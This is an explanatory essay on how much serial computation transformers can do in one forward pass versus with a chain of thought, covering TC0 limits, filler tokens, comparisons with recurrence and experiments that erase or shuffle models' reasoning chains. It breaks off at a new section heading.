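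The main difficulty is that each token has to find the right partner in every round, which takes arithmetic on positions. Seven layers can divide one small whole number by another, m. They mark the tokens whose positions are multiples of m. Each remaining token copies the quotient from the nearest marked token before it, then counts how many tokens share that quotient to get the remainder. The later layers use the quotients and remainders to look up the answer for the given number, then clear the intermediate values.

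They calculated how far a network of a given depth could get. With 32 layers, it could recognise any regular language in strings of up to 107 symbols and solve connectivity for up to 128 points. With 80 layers, the limits rise to about 440,000 symbols and 2.1 billion points. Their figures fit two simple rules. Strings need five layers plus four for every doubling of the length, and graphs need 18 layers plus two for every doubling of the number of points. The same rules give rough figures for the Gemma models:

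| Layers | Example of a model | Longest string | Most points in a graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | Gemma 3 1B | 38 | 16 |
| 32 | Smaller Llama 3.1 | 107 | 128 |
| 62 | Gemma 3 27B | About 19,000 | About 4 million |
| 80 | Llama 3.1 70B | About 440,000 | About 2.1 billion |

By the rule for strings, a 40-layer network could follow about 430 swaps if each swap were one symbol, compared with 40 at one swap per layer. These numbers are guarantees that suitable weights exist, so a better construction might handle larger problems at the same depth. The figures for graphs also account only for depth, and a graph with 2 billion points would not fit in a prompt.

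Width is a poor substitute for these extra layers. Suppose a network has a small, fixed number of stages in which to find the ball after 100 swaps. It could split the list into ten blocks of ten and work out, for each block, where a ball starting in each place would end up. Then it could check every route the ball might take through the nine boundaries between blocks, all at once, and keep the one that fits the blocks' results. There are 5⁹ such routes, or about 2 million. For 10,000 swaps in blocks of 100, there would be 99 boundaries and about 10⁶⁹ routes, while merging in pairs would need only 14 rounds.

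Merrill and Sabharwal proved a general version of this, again assuming the standard conjecture. A network of fixed depth could recognise regular languages only if its width grew faster than any fixed power of the input length n. If it used written steps instead, their number would have to grow faster than log n. For these problems, then, depth has to grow less than width or the number of written steps.

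### When the tables get too big

Merging works well for five cups because the tables stay small. In the harder version of the puzzle, with a deck of 52 cards and swaps that depend on the current arrangement, the tables are astronomically large. A deck of fixed size still has a fixed number of arrangements, so the theorem about regular languages applies, and about log n layers are enough in principle. But storing the tables would take an impractically wide network. Theorems about growing inputs can therefore make a problem look easier than it is, as well as harder.

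If the deck can grow with the list, the theorem no longer applies. A swap that depends on where some card lies can act as a logic gate, with the card's position storing a 1 or a 0, and a long enough list of such swaps can imitate any circuit. The puzzle is then P-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in P. If it could be solved in about log n depth with a reasonable number of gates, every problem in P would have an equally shallow solution, which few theorists expect.

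This makes the argument about recurrence more precise. A modest stack of layers can replace a great many serial steps if human planning is like following the five cups, but no practical stack can if it is more like following the growing deck.

### A bound without conjectures

In 2024, Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu proved a limit that doesn't depend on any conjecture, using the problem of function composition. The problem can be pictured as rows of lockers, where each locker contains the number of a locker in the next row. Someone opens a given locker in the first row, goes to the locker with that number in the second, and so on to the last row. Each row is a function from one locker number to another, and the prompt lists the contents of all the lockers. There were only five cups, but the number of lockers in a row grows with the length of the prompt, so the tables are no longer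 small.

They showed that a network with L layers can't always follow L such functions in a row if it is too narrow for the length of the prompt. As Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, states the result, the network fails whenever

H × d × p ≤ n^(2^(−4L)).

Here H is the number of attention heads in each layer, which are attention operations that run in parallel. A head handles d numbers of p bits each, and n is the number of tokens in the prompt. The product on the left is a kind of bandwidth, because it limits how much information a token can take in from other tokens in one layer.

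These lower bounds do not rely on conjectures, partly because the networks are decoders, in which each token can use only itself and the tokens before it. In an encoder, every token can use the whole text. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that similar lower bounds for encoders would be a technical breakthrough, because they would imply new limits on a type of constant-depth circuit.

How long does a prompt have to be before the bound applies to a real model? Kurtulush worked this out for Qwen-2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba with 28 layers. It has 28 heads, each handling 128 numbers of 16 bits, so the bandwidth is 28 × 128 × 16 = 57,344. Rearranging the formula gives the shortest prompt for which it guarantees failure:

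n = 57,344^(2^112) ≈ 10^(2.5 × 10³⁴).

That is a 1 followed by about 2.5 × 10³⁴ zeros. The number of atoms in the observable universe, about 10⁸⁰, is a 1 followed by only 80 zeros. Even a single layer with the same bandwidth would need a prompt of about 10⁷⁶ tokens, so the many layers of modern networks are only part of the problem. For the larger 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen, which has 64 layers, the number of zeros itself has 78 digits.

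The bound establishes, without unproved assumptions, that a moderate amount of width can't always replace depth. But it gives no reason to expect that any real model will fail on any real prompt. The true limit is presumably far lower than the formula gives, since the formula comes from a proof technique and not from a search for the shortest prompt that a network fails on.

### Finite prompts, hard cases and training

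The TC0 theorem has a similar weakness. It compares a fixed network with inputs that grow without limit, whereas every real model has a maximum prompt length. For inputs up to any given length, some network of constant depth can solve any problem, if only by storing the answers. The theorem is a useful guide to how quickly the required resources grow, but Merrill and Sabharwal's figures are more informative about this than the complexity classes. If 62 layers are enough for about 19,000 steps, it hardly matters for following a chess game or a short story that they aren't enough for every length.

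A second limitation is that the theorem concerns the worst case. If a problem lies outside TC0, every fixed-depth network gets some long inputs wrong, but it might still get most of them right. Many inputs are much easier than the hardest ones. For example, if a story mentions Anna's latest position, her earlier ones no longer matter. The five cups are unusual because random lists are about as hard as the hardest ones. Anyone can disguise a particular list as a random one with the same answer by inserting random shuffles that cancel each other out, so a network that was reliable on random lists could be used to solve every list.

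All these theorems are about which functions a network can compute with some setting of its weights. The negative results therefore also apply to trained networks, because training can't find weights that don't exist. The positive results are weaker evidence about what trained networks compute. They show that weights for merging exist, but training might produce something else, such as a rule that works only for short lists.

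There is some evidence that training finds shallow solutions. Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers of different depths on hard regular languages and found that the depth they needed grew with log n, close to what the theory predicted. Liu and colleagues also found that ordinary training could produce shortcuts for many automata, though these often failed on inputs unlike those in training. Both studies used small networks and artificial problems, where the whole network could specialise in a single task. A language model has to learn such methods alongside everything else, from text that seldom contains long lists of swaps.

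## How does a chain of thought add depth, and is it the same as recurrence?

A single forward pass fails when a problem needs more dependent steps than the model's layers can carry out and the steps are too hard to merge. A model that writes out its steps can take them one at a time and use the text to keep track of its progress.

### One swap per line

Label the five cups A to E from left to right, with the ball under A. A model could work through the eight swaps by writing the row of cups after each one:

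| Places swapped | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | BACDE |
| 3 and 4 | BADCE |
| 2 and 3 | BDACE |
| 4 and 5 | BDAEC |
| 1 and 3 | ADBEC |
| 2 and 5 | ACBED |
| 1 and 4 | ECBAD |
| 3 and 5 | ECDAB |

Cup A ends up in place 4, so the ball is there too.

To write the sixth row, the model needs the number of rows it has already written (five), the sixth swap in the question ("2 and 5"), and the previous row (ADBEC). Attention can fetch all of this from the text in a few layers, and swapping two cups takes few additional layers. Row 6,000 would need no more layers than row 6.

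When the model followed one swap per layer in a single pass, the row after the sixth swap was available only from layer 6 upward. Once the model has written that row as text, the next pass can use it from the first layer. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as resetting the depth of the intermediate result to zero. The total serial depth is then the sum of the depths of the passes. By DeepMind's count, one pass of Gemma 3 1B is at most 4,490 gate steps long, so 1,000 written tokens allow up to about 4.5 million gate steps in series.

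Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on lists of random shuffles of five objects. Networks that had to answer at once mostly scored about 20%, the same as guessing a number from 1 to 5, while networks that wrote out the arrangement after each shuffle did well. To test whether the written steps helped only by teaching the networks more, the researchers trained others to report the arrangement after each shuffle without reading their own reports back. These networks got the same information in training but had no loop, and they also did poorly.

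### From cups to any computation

The same method works for much more than cups. Li and colleagues proved that a transformer with a constant number of layers can evaluate any circuit of T gates by writing about T tokens. They order the gates so that each comes after the gates that feed it, and the model writes each gate's output, true or false, as one token.

A circuit that checks whether A is false and B is true needs a NOT gate for A, then an AND gate that combines the result with B. When both conditions hold, the model writes "true" for the NOT gate and then "true" for the AND gate. At each step, attention fetches the one or two values the next gate needs, and the rest of the layer computes the gate's output. In the proof, the position encodings (the numbers that mark each token's place in the text) also store the circuit's wiring, which determines which gate comes next.

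A chain like this computes about one gate per token, so a circuit with a million gates in ten layers needs about a million tokens, although ten rounds of parallel work would be enough. Li and colleagues showed that a wider network can do more with each token. If the list of numbers for each token can grow as a fixed power of the input length n, each token can record the result of a whole TC0 computation. A chain of T tokens can then perform about T of these computations in sequence, each able to use the results of the ones before.

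The proof stores the wiring in the position encodings, so it needs a different network for each input length. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) used a single network for all input lengths and had it imitate a Turing machine. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer, with a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a fixed table of rules. For each combination of internal state and symbol under the head, the table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move the head and the next state.

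Copying out the whole tape after every step would take far too many tokens. Instead, each token records only what changed: the new state, the symbol written and the direction of the move. Before the network can write the next token, it has to work out which symbol is now under the head, which takes three operations:

1. Recover the head position by adding up all the moves so far.
2. Find the last visit, meaning the most recent token at which the head was in that same cell.
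3. Read the symbol that the machine wrote on that visit. If the head has never been there, the cell still has its original contents.

Suppose the head starts at cell 1. The machine writes X and moves right, writes Y and moves right, then writes Z and moves left. Two moves right and one left put the head in cell 2. The second token records the head's last visit there, when the machine wrote Y, so the machine now reads Y. The network looks up the rule for Y and the current state and writes the fourth token.

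Attention computes averages rather than sums. If the tape head has moved a net 6 cells to the right, the average is 0.6 after 10 tokens but 0.4 after 15, so the network can't match the two visits directly. But it can also compute 1 divided by the number of tokens, which gives the pairs (0.6, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.067). Both pairs point in the same direction as (6, 1), so they become identical when rescaled to a standard length. Transformers already contain an operation that does this, so attention can match them.

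All of this takes a constant number of layers, so a transformer can simulate t steps of a Turing machine by writing t tokens, plus a few more for the answer. The proof assumes an idealized kind of attention that averages only over the best-matching tokens, and a slightly generalized form of rescaling. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gets a similar result with low-precision numbers and the softmax attention that real models use. In that construction, the depth and width have to grow with the logarithm of the number of steps, partly because the network finds the last visit by binary search.

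Merrill and Sabharwal also worked out an upper limit on what a chain can do. A Turing machine can simulate a transformer by going through all the earlier tokens for each token it processes. If the prompt has n tokens and the chain has t, this takes about n² + t² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. So a problem that takes a Turing machine about n³ steps needs a chain of between n^1.5 and n³ tokens. If chains can be as long as any fixed power of n, fixed-depth transformers solve exactly the problems in P, whereas without a chain they can solve only problems in TC0.

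Merrill and Sabharwal caution that their construction shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them.

### How long a chain has to be

Very short chains of thought add almost nothing in theory. If every token is either true or false, a chain of ten tokens can take only 1,024 forms. A circuit can check all of them in parallel, testing whether the network would have written each token given the ones before it, and keep the only chain that passes. This makes the circuit only slightly deeper. If the length of the chain grows no faster than log n, where n is the input length, the number of possible chains grows no faster than a fixed power of n. Li and colleagues used this argument to show that transformers with chains this short stay within TC0. A chain of 1,000 true-or-false tokens can take about 10³⁰¹ forms, too many for any circuit of reasonable size to check.

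This result has little bearing on real models, because it treats the vocabulary size as a small constant. A model that chooses each token from 100,000 options can write 10⁵⁰ different ten-token sequences. No network is wide enough to try them all, so even ten tokens could help a great deal in practice.

In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied transformers in which each attention head copies from a single best-matching token. They proved that the chain of thought must grow at least in proportion to the input for four problems: deciding whether a string has an odd or even number of 1s (its parity), multiplying two numbers, finding a median, and deciding whether a route exists through a network of one-way links.

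The proof for parity shows why. Fixing some of the input bits in advance can force the attention heads to attend to particular positions, so that each activation depends on only a few of the remaining bits. Every token in the chain then also depends on only a few bits, so a short chain leaves some bits with no influence on the answer. But flipping any single bit changes the parity, so the network must get some inputs wrong. By contrast, one attention head can check whether all the bits are 1 by looking for a 0.

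This means such a network can either follow a process with a fixed number of states with no chain at all, or it needs a chain that grows in proportion to the input. Tracking the five cups requires the growing chain, so a network of this kind can't follow n swaps by writing only √n rows, whichever rows it chooses.

A chain can still skip a constant fraction of the steps. Amiri and colleagues trained transformers to compute the parity of strings of up to 500 bits, with a chain that recorded the running parity. The transformers still succeeded when the chain recorded it only after every second or third bit, but failed when the gaps were longer. For multiplication, the chain can be shortened by more than a constant factor. The method taught in school takes about n² steps for two n-digit numbers, but they found a chain of about n log n tokens, based on the Fourier transform, which is close to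 the minimum they proved.

These bounds cover the worst case and one simplified kind of attention. Ordinary softmax attention can take averages, so in principle it can count the 1s in a string without a chain of thought. But Amiri and colleagues point out that real transformers have trouble learning parity on long strings unless they can write out the steps. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether some other kind of transformer could learn these problems and solve them with much shorter chains.

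Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* that there is no length beyond which a longer chain stops helping. For any reasonable length r(n) that is at least n, and any ε above zero, some problems are solvable with chains of about r(n)^(1+ε) tokens but not with chains of about r(n). For example, chains of length n^1.01 solve strictly more problems than chains of length n.

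The proof starts from a cruder comparison with Turing machines. A Turing machine can simulate any chain of t tokens within t³ steps, and a chain of t⁹ tokens can simulate any t⁹ steps of a Turing machine. Turing machines have long been known to solve more problems in t⁹ steps than in t³, so chains of t⁹ tokens must solve more problems than chains of t tokens.

To narrow the gap, suppose chains of n^1.1 tokens solved nothing that chains of n tokens couldn't. If a problem can be solved with n^1.2 tokens, we can pad each input with blanks to a length of about n^1.09. The original chain's length is then the padded length to the power 1.1, so by assumption a chain about as long as the padded input is enough. The model can write the blanks itself, and for large n the blanks and the shorter chain together fit within n^1.1 tokens. So n^1.2 tokens solve nothing more than n^1.1 do. Repeating the argument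 eventually makes chains of n⁹ tokens no better than chains of n, which contradicts the cruder fact.

The theorem ignores constant factors, so it doesn't imply that a chain of 1,072 tokens can solve a problem that a chain of 1,000 can't. It also doesn't apply to chains shorter than the input, and it proves that suitable problems exist without identifying a familiar one.

### Dots instead of words

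Researchers replace the chain of thought with filler tokens, usually a row of dots, to test whether written steps help only by giving the network more time. If so, any text should work as well.

A row of dots adds width and almost no depth. The network has all the dots from the start, so it can process the question, a thousand dots and the place for the answer in a single pass. The longest sequence of dependent steps still goes up through the layers once. The dots add width because the network keeps a separate list of numbers for each one and can use these lists to work on many things in parallel.

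*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) uses a problem that suits this kind of help. Given a list of numbers such as 01, 10, 73 and 27, the network has to decide whether any three of them add up to a multiple of 10 in each digit. Here the last three do, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both equal 10. Twelve numbers form 220 triples but only 66 pairs. Each dot can add up one pair in one layer and look for a third number that completes the triple in the next. The answer token then checks whether any dot found one.

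A transformer with four layers and 34 million parameters reached 100% accuracy on this task with dots, whereas networks without dots failed even after five times as many training steps. The network learned to use the dots only if its training also included written chains whose steps could all run in parallel. When the written chains were more like human reasoning, with later steps depending on earlier results, it couldn't learn to do the same work over dots.

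Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) showed in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* that fixed-depth transformers can solve exactly the problems in TC0 if the number of filler tokens can grow as any fixed power of the input length n. Theorists already knew that these transformers couldn't solve problems outside TC0, but not that filler would let them solve every problem in it. In the construction, each filler token represents one combination of input positions, so n³ tokens can check every set of three positions at once.

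Getting beyond TC⁰ takes more depth. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer that uses filler and repeats a block of layers about log n times can solve exactly the problems in TC¹, the class with the same gates as TC⁰ but a depth proportional to log n. That is enough to follow the five cups by merging. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* that these results hold for different kinds of attention and different widths, and that what matters is depth and numerical precision.

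Filler tokens can be a very poor substitute for a written chain of thought. In Amiri and colleagues' simplified networks, a written chain can find the parity of n bits in about n tokens, but a row of dots would need a length that grows faster than any fixed power of n to do the same.

For several years the dots seemed not to help commercial models. Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with them than when they answered immediately. Ryan Greenblatt later found that newer models do benefit from such filler. Counting from 1 to 300 before answering raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that require chaining three facts.

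In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) looked inside two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, to find out what they do with the dots. One task gave the models a small system of equations, such as ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, and then asked a question like "what is 3da − 79?" Each step depends on the one before, giving 51, 102, 81, 243 and finally 164. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. In their tests, filler placed before the question didn't help.

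They then decoded the activity in each layer into the number it most resembled. Without filler, DeepSeek V3 worked through the steps at the position where it had to answer, with early values in lower layers and later ones in higher layers. With 25 filler dots, the values appeared in the same layer order but were spread across the dots. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. Brauer and colleagues concluded that computation over filler looks more like an ordinary single pass spread over more positions than like a written derivation, as the theory predicts.

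The values at the dots also affect the answer. The researchers copied the activity at the dots from one problem into another with the same arithmetic but a different intermediate value. Across 409 such pairs, this raised the first problem's answer from a typical rank of 236 among the model's candidates to 15, but the model gave that answer only 6% of the time.

Five dependent steps easily fit in the layers of a large model. The difficulty is probably in finding the right equations and getting each step right before the layers run out. Extra positions could help with both, which may be why extra width doubles accuracy even though the steps depend on each other.

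Dots are no longer filler if the model chooses them based on its intermediate results. The circuit construction needs only two tokens, one for true and one for false. A model that wrote a dot for true and a comma for false would therefore have the full depth of a chain of thought, though a reader would see only punctuation. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist but gives no reason to expect ordinary training to find them.

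### A narrow loop with a permanent record

The loop through text adds a lot of serial depth. By the earlier estimates, one pass of Gemma 3 1B is equivalent to 0.13 seconds of neurons firing in series if each layer counts as one neuron's response, or 1.4 seconds if we count gate steps. A chain of 10,000 tokens would then be equivalent to between about 20 minutes and four hours of serial firing, or only a few minutes if each firing counts for several layers.

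But very little information goes round this loop. Gemma 3 1B chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 262,000, so a token can carry at most 18 bits. The top layer holds 1,152 numbers of 16 bits each for the same token, or 18,432 bits, which Svete and colleagues call the network's volume. So at most about a thousandth of what the top layer can hold gets back to the bottom. A loop in the cortex, by contrast, can carry the activity of a great many neurons at once.

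The limit applies only to information that has to return to lower layers, because attention can still carry the full lists of numbers to higher layers at later tokens.

How much this matters depends on how much information must be stored to solve the problem. The five cups can be in 120 different orders, so recording one takes only 7 bits, which could fit in a single token. Recording the order of a shuffled deck of 52 cards takes about 226 bits, or at least 13 tokens of 18 bits each, so writing out the whole deck after every swap would be slow.

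The model doesn't have to write out the whole deck at every step, because the earlier text stays in its context. As in the Turing machine simulation, each line needs to record only the two cards that moved and their new places. If the next instruction depends on where the king of hearts is, the model can attend to the latest line that mentions it, or to the starting order if no line does. A narrow loop can therefore track a large state, as long as each step changes only a little of it.

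This record makes the loop different from one that passes along only its current state. Mohtashami, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *CoTFormer*, observe that writing a chain of thought looks like running the same network repeatedly, as a recurrent network does, except that later tokens can also attend to earlier ones. To test whether this access helps, they built two versions of a network that repeats its layers. The version that could look back at all its earlier rounds predicted web text slightly better at every size they tested.

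The loops in a brain don't keep an exact copy of each step. Each round changes the activity that the next round starts from, and whatever the brain doesn't store in memory is lost. This is partly why people do long division on paper. A model with a chain of thought always has its written steps available, and it can check a line it wrote 5,000 tokens ago as easily as the last one.

The record also works as memory in a strict sense. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a machine simulating the transformer could erase all its activations after each pass, keep only the text, and recompute them as needed. So a model's memory for a problem grows by only one token with each step.

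### Is it recurrence?

Researchers disagree about whether to call this recurrence, partly because they mean different things by the word.

Zhang, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan (2024), in *Autoregressive + Chain of Thought ≃ Recurrent*, come closest to equating chain of thought with recurrence. In their terms, a recurrent network computes its next state from its previous state, while a language model computes its next state from the tokens it has already written. Those tokens may leave out something the next step needs. Suppose a model has to say whether each Fibonacci number is above 1,000. Each number is the sum of the previous two, so a list of "no" answers isn't enough to work out the next one, and the model would have to recompute the sequence from the beginning every time. If it also writes down the numbers, it needs only the last two. A chain of thought therefore approximates recurrence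 by putting the missing part of the state into the text.

But they overstate how much needs this treatment. They say that keeping track of a chess game allows no parallel work because each position depends on the one before. But if the notation marks special moves such as castling, each move just carries the contents of one square to another, so moves can be merged in pairs like the cup swaps. Decisions about which move to play next can't be merged so easily.

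Merrill and Sabharwal are a little more cautious and call each token "a kind of recurrent state". Mozer and colleagues accept that a chain of thought carries signals from the top of a transformer to the bottom, and so keeps the state moving forward, but they reserve "recurrence" for networks that have to go through a text step by step during training. A transformer doesn't have to, because when it trains on a written solution to the cup puzzle, it already has every row and can practise all eight swaps at once. A network that passes on a hidden state can't practise the eighth swap until it has worked through the first seven. When developers train a model by rewarding its own chains of thought, the model has to write them one token at a time, but it can then learn from all the steps together.

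The difference in training doesn't affect how many steps a system can take in series. A chain of thought lets a fixed stack of layers compute anything a recurrent network could compute in a reasonable number of steps, although the chain may need many tokens for each step if most of the state changes every time.

The difference between a chain of thought and recurrence matters more for thinking that people do without noticing. Mozer and colleagues call written reasoning a "cop out" for such inferences, mainly because every small update uses time and takes up space in the text. They find it natural to talk to oneself while working through a calculus problem, but "a bit weird" to have to keep reminding oneself how two characters in a book are related.

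A transformer can often just attend to the page that explained the relationship. Cases like the fisherman's bank are difficult because the reader has to infer the answer. Writing the inference down would make it available to the lower layers, but the model would have to predict which of its many small inferences it was going to need.

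## How much can trained models work out without writing steps down?

The theorems show what one forward pass could do with the right weights, but training may not find those weights. Researchers therefore test trained models by making them answer immediately and comparing those answers with the ones the same models give after a chain of thought.

### Arithmetic and facts

In 2025 Zayne Sprague and colleagues published a broad comparison of models' answers with and without written reasoning, drawing on more than 100 papers and 20 datasets. According to Kurtulush's summary, written reasoning helped mainly with mathematics and symbolic reasoning and did little for other tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, 95% of the total gain came from questions where the question or the model's response contained an equals sign.

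Kurtulush then tested whether serial depth could explain the pattern, using three open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The models either had to answer within a few dozen tokens or could first reason for up to 2,048 tokens.

| Benchmark | Questions | Change in accuracy from writing steps (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School arithmetic in words | +54 to +68 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | +55 to +68 |
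| MMLU | Exams in 57 subjects | +2 to +5 |
| ARC-Challenge | School science | 0 to +3 |
| HumanEval | Short Python functions | −29 to +23 |

The coding results are hard to interpret. Writing a function takes many tokens, so even the "immediate" condition allowed 256 and didn't test a single forward pass. Kurtulush also has no explanation for why the smallest model did so much worse when it explained its code first.

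Within the arithmetic benchmark, the models' immediate answers got worse as the number of steps in the solution rose. The largest model, Qwen-2.5-32B, scored as follows:

| Calculator steps in the solution | Immediate answer | After a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 98% |
| 2 to 3 | 54% | 95% |
| 4 to 6 | 18% | 92% |
| 7 or more (only 14 problems) | 7% | 93% |

Memorised answers might have raised these scores, so Kurtulush reran the arithmetic test with different names and numbers in the same problems. Writing out the steps still raised scores by 60 to 65 points. Memorisation is harder to rule out on the two knowledge benchmarks, because the models may have seen many of the questions in training. They scored 69% to 95% on these benchmarks without reasoning, which left little room to improve.

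The depth labels in this study are heuristic. Kurtulush counted calculator steps for GSM8K and equations for MATH, and assigned each benchmark as a whole to a complexity class. When another language model classified individual questions by type of computation, its agreement with Kurtulush's labels was 0.29 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), below the 0.7 Kurtulush had aimed for.

The study's description of school arithmetic as "P-complete" also means little when the problems take only two to eight steps. Qwen-2.5-32B has 64 layers, or eight for each step of the longest problems. A shortage of layers can therefore be only part of the reason it fails, and the rest must be how well it learned to use them in training.

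### The ceiling of a task

Kurtulush's two conditions differ in the amount of computation as well as in the writing, so the gain could come from the extra passes rather than from what the model writes in them. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) separates these explanations by letting a model finish its chain of thought and then replacing the text.

The ceiling of a task is the best accuracy that any shallow method can reach on it, where a shallow method is a circuit of constant depth and polynomial size built from TC0 gates. A forward pass is such a circuit, and so is any fixed number of passes, since ten passes through 40 layers make 400 layers however long the input is.

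The best accuracy a shallow circuit can reach depends on which inputs the task contains. In the five-cup task, suppose the lists are random and every shuffle is even, meaning that an even number of swaps could produce it. The cups can then end in 60 arrangements, and on long lists no shallow circuit does noticeably better than guessing, which is right 1 time in 60. If the lists can also contain odd shuffles, there are 120 possible arrangements, but a circuit can rule out half of them by counting the odd shuffles. The ceiling is again 1 in 60, which is now twice as good as guessing. If nearly every list has at most three shuffles that move any cup, a circuit can pick those out and combine them. The ceiling is then close to 100%, although every shallow circuit still gets some lists wrong.

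A circuit that did even slightly better than guessing on random lists of even shuffles could be used to solve every such list. Someone could disguise one list as many random ones, give them to the circuit, and work out the right answer from the pattern of its outputs. The standard conjecture rules out a circuit that solves every list, so it also rules out even a small advantage on random ones.

He and colleagues prove three theorems about what this means for a model with a chain of thought.

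- Necessity: if dots, random tokens or a repeat of the question replace the finished chain, accuracy falls to the ceiling or below. The passes that wrote the chain no longer affect the answer, so only shallow computation remains.
- Depth: no shallow procedure can write the chain of a model that beats the ceiling, even approximately. Suppose a model tracks the even shuffles correctly 95% of the time. A perfect shallow imitation of its chains would let it score 95% with shallow work alone. Any real imitation must therefore differ from the model's chains by at least 0.93, on a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no chain in common.
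- Locality: once the chain is finished, a shallow circuit can read the answer from the question and the chain. The model itself produces the answer in one more pass, and one pass is shallow.

By the depth theorem, no training method can compress the reasoning for such a task into a fixed number of tokens. It is not known how fast the chain has to grow, but He et al. conjecture that n shuffles need a chain of at least about n/log n tokens.

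These theorems hold for any transformer with a fixed number of layers that computes with numbers of about log n bits on inputs of length n, however it was trained. They don't give the value of the ceiling. For the cups, deriving that value requires random lists and a slightly stronger form of the usual conjecture, in which every shallow circuit family fails at all sufficiently long lengths, not just at infinitely many. If the numbers have a constant number of bits, deciding whether a string has an odd or even number of 1s can replace the cups, and the result needs no conjecture.

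Like the earlier theorems about TC0, these don't determine how long a list has to be before a particular model fails.

### What small networks learned

He and colleagues measured that length by training transformers with two, four or eight layers on the even shuffles. Networks that wrote out the running arrangement got every list right, up to 128 shuffles. When filler, random tokens or a fixed template replaced their chains, they scored between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing (1.7%). Networks trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer also depended on their chains, scoring 71% to 80% with them and less than 2% without them.

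Other networks had to answer without a chain. To make sure that weak training wasn't the reason for failure, the researchers gave them the correct running arrangement at every position as a training target. The networks could still follow only the beginning of a long list:

| Layers | Shuffles followed correctly |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 8 |
| 4 | About 30 |
| 8 | About 110 |

A network that followed one shuffle per layer would have stopped at 2, 4 and 8 shuffles. These networks must have combined several shuffles in each layer, so they had learned some form of merging from ordinary training. An eight-layer network that does only this task can follow about 110 dependent steps, while a 64-layer language model fails most arithmetic problems of four to six steps. Depth is clearly not the only limit on what a language model can answer without writing steps down.

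Two of the experiments show the limits of training rather than depth. One used a puzzle that combines even shuffles of four cups with a five-position dial. A shallow circuit can solve it with several rounds of counting, but on lists of 128 items, the networks without a chain of thought scored 25%. They had learned the part of the answer that a single count reveals and guessed among the remaining four possibilities.

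In the other, four-layer networks wrote down only every second running arrangement, or every fourth, and so on. None did better than guessing. He and colleagues present this as evidence that a chain must grow with the input, but a chain half as long as the list also grows with the input. A design that can merge about 30 shuffles in one pass should easily combine two for each written step. The networks probably failed because their training never showed them the skipped arrangements.

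### Erasing and shuffling real chains

The same team gave a text version of the puzzle to Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. An object starts in one of 60 named orientations, such as "Upright-North", and the prompt lists a series of rotations and the effect of each. With a chain of thought of up to 2,048 tokens, the largest model was right 62% of the time after four rotations and 29% after eight. With no chain of thought, or with filler in its place, every model scored 3% or less for every number of rotations tested.

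This is weak evidence about serial depth, because the models did just as badly without a chain of thought on the control puzzles whose ceiling is 100%. Four rotations also shouldn't use up the largest model's 64 layers. The models more likely had trouble chaining lookups through a large, unfamiliar table.

Mathematics benchmarks are closer to what people use these models for, though nobody knows their ceilings. He and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B and three smaller models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Replacing the chain of thought with filler lowered accuracy by 52 to 60 percentage points. Qwen3-32B lost 82 points on the 2024 AIME, a harder American competition, and 69 on the 2025 AIME. The filler gave each model as many positions as its own chain did, so the benefit must come from the chain's content.

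The models still solved 13% to 33% of MATH-500 without their chains, and the largest solved the most. He et al. go too far in describing this remaining accuracy as what a model can do without any serial computation, because a pass through 64 layers is a series of dependent steps.

The loss might also exaggerate the limits of a single pass, since these models were trained to answer after a real chain and a block of filler is unfamiliar input. But in Kurtulush's test, Qwen-2.5-32B, an ordinary model that had to answer without a chain, solved 32% of a sample of MATH problems. So models of this size solve about a third of such problems under both ways of removing the chain.

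When the researchers cut the chain short, Qwen3-32B rarely solved a problem unless the part they kept already contained the answer. On the 2024 AIME, the figures were:

| Share of the chain kept | Correct answers | Answer already in the kept part |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13% | 16% |
| 50% | 33% | 38% |
| 75% | 60% | 68% |

So the model seldom worked out the remaining steps without writing them down. Some of the matches in the last column may be coincidences, because an AIME answer is a whole number below 1,000 and could appear in the text for another reason.

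Shuffling the chain's sentences into a random order changed accuracy by at most 0.045 on any model and benchmark. The order may still have mattered while the model was writing, because by the end some sentence states the answer and the model only has to find it. Shuffling the individual tokens was as harmful as deleting the chain. With its tokens shuffled, Qwen3-32B solved no AIME problems and 33% of MATH-500, although the right answer still appeared in 33% to 45% of the shuffled chains.

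He et al. argue that this happens because putting the tokens back in order is serial work, which a single pass can't do. A simpler explanation is that thousands of shuffled tokens may include dozens of numbers, with nothing to mark which one was the answer. The same paper proves that a drop after shuffling can come entirely from how the final pass reads disordered text, so the drop gives no information about the chain. Only the experiments that remove the chain's content altogether support the theory directly.

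### Two facts in one pass

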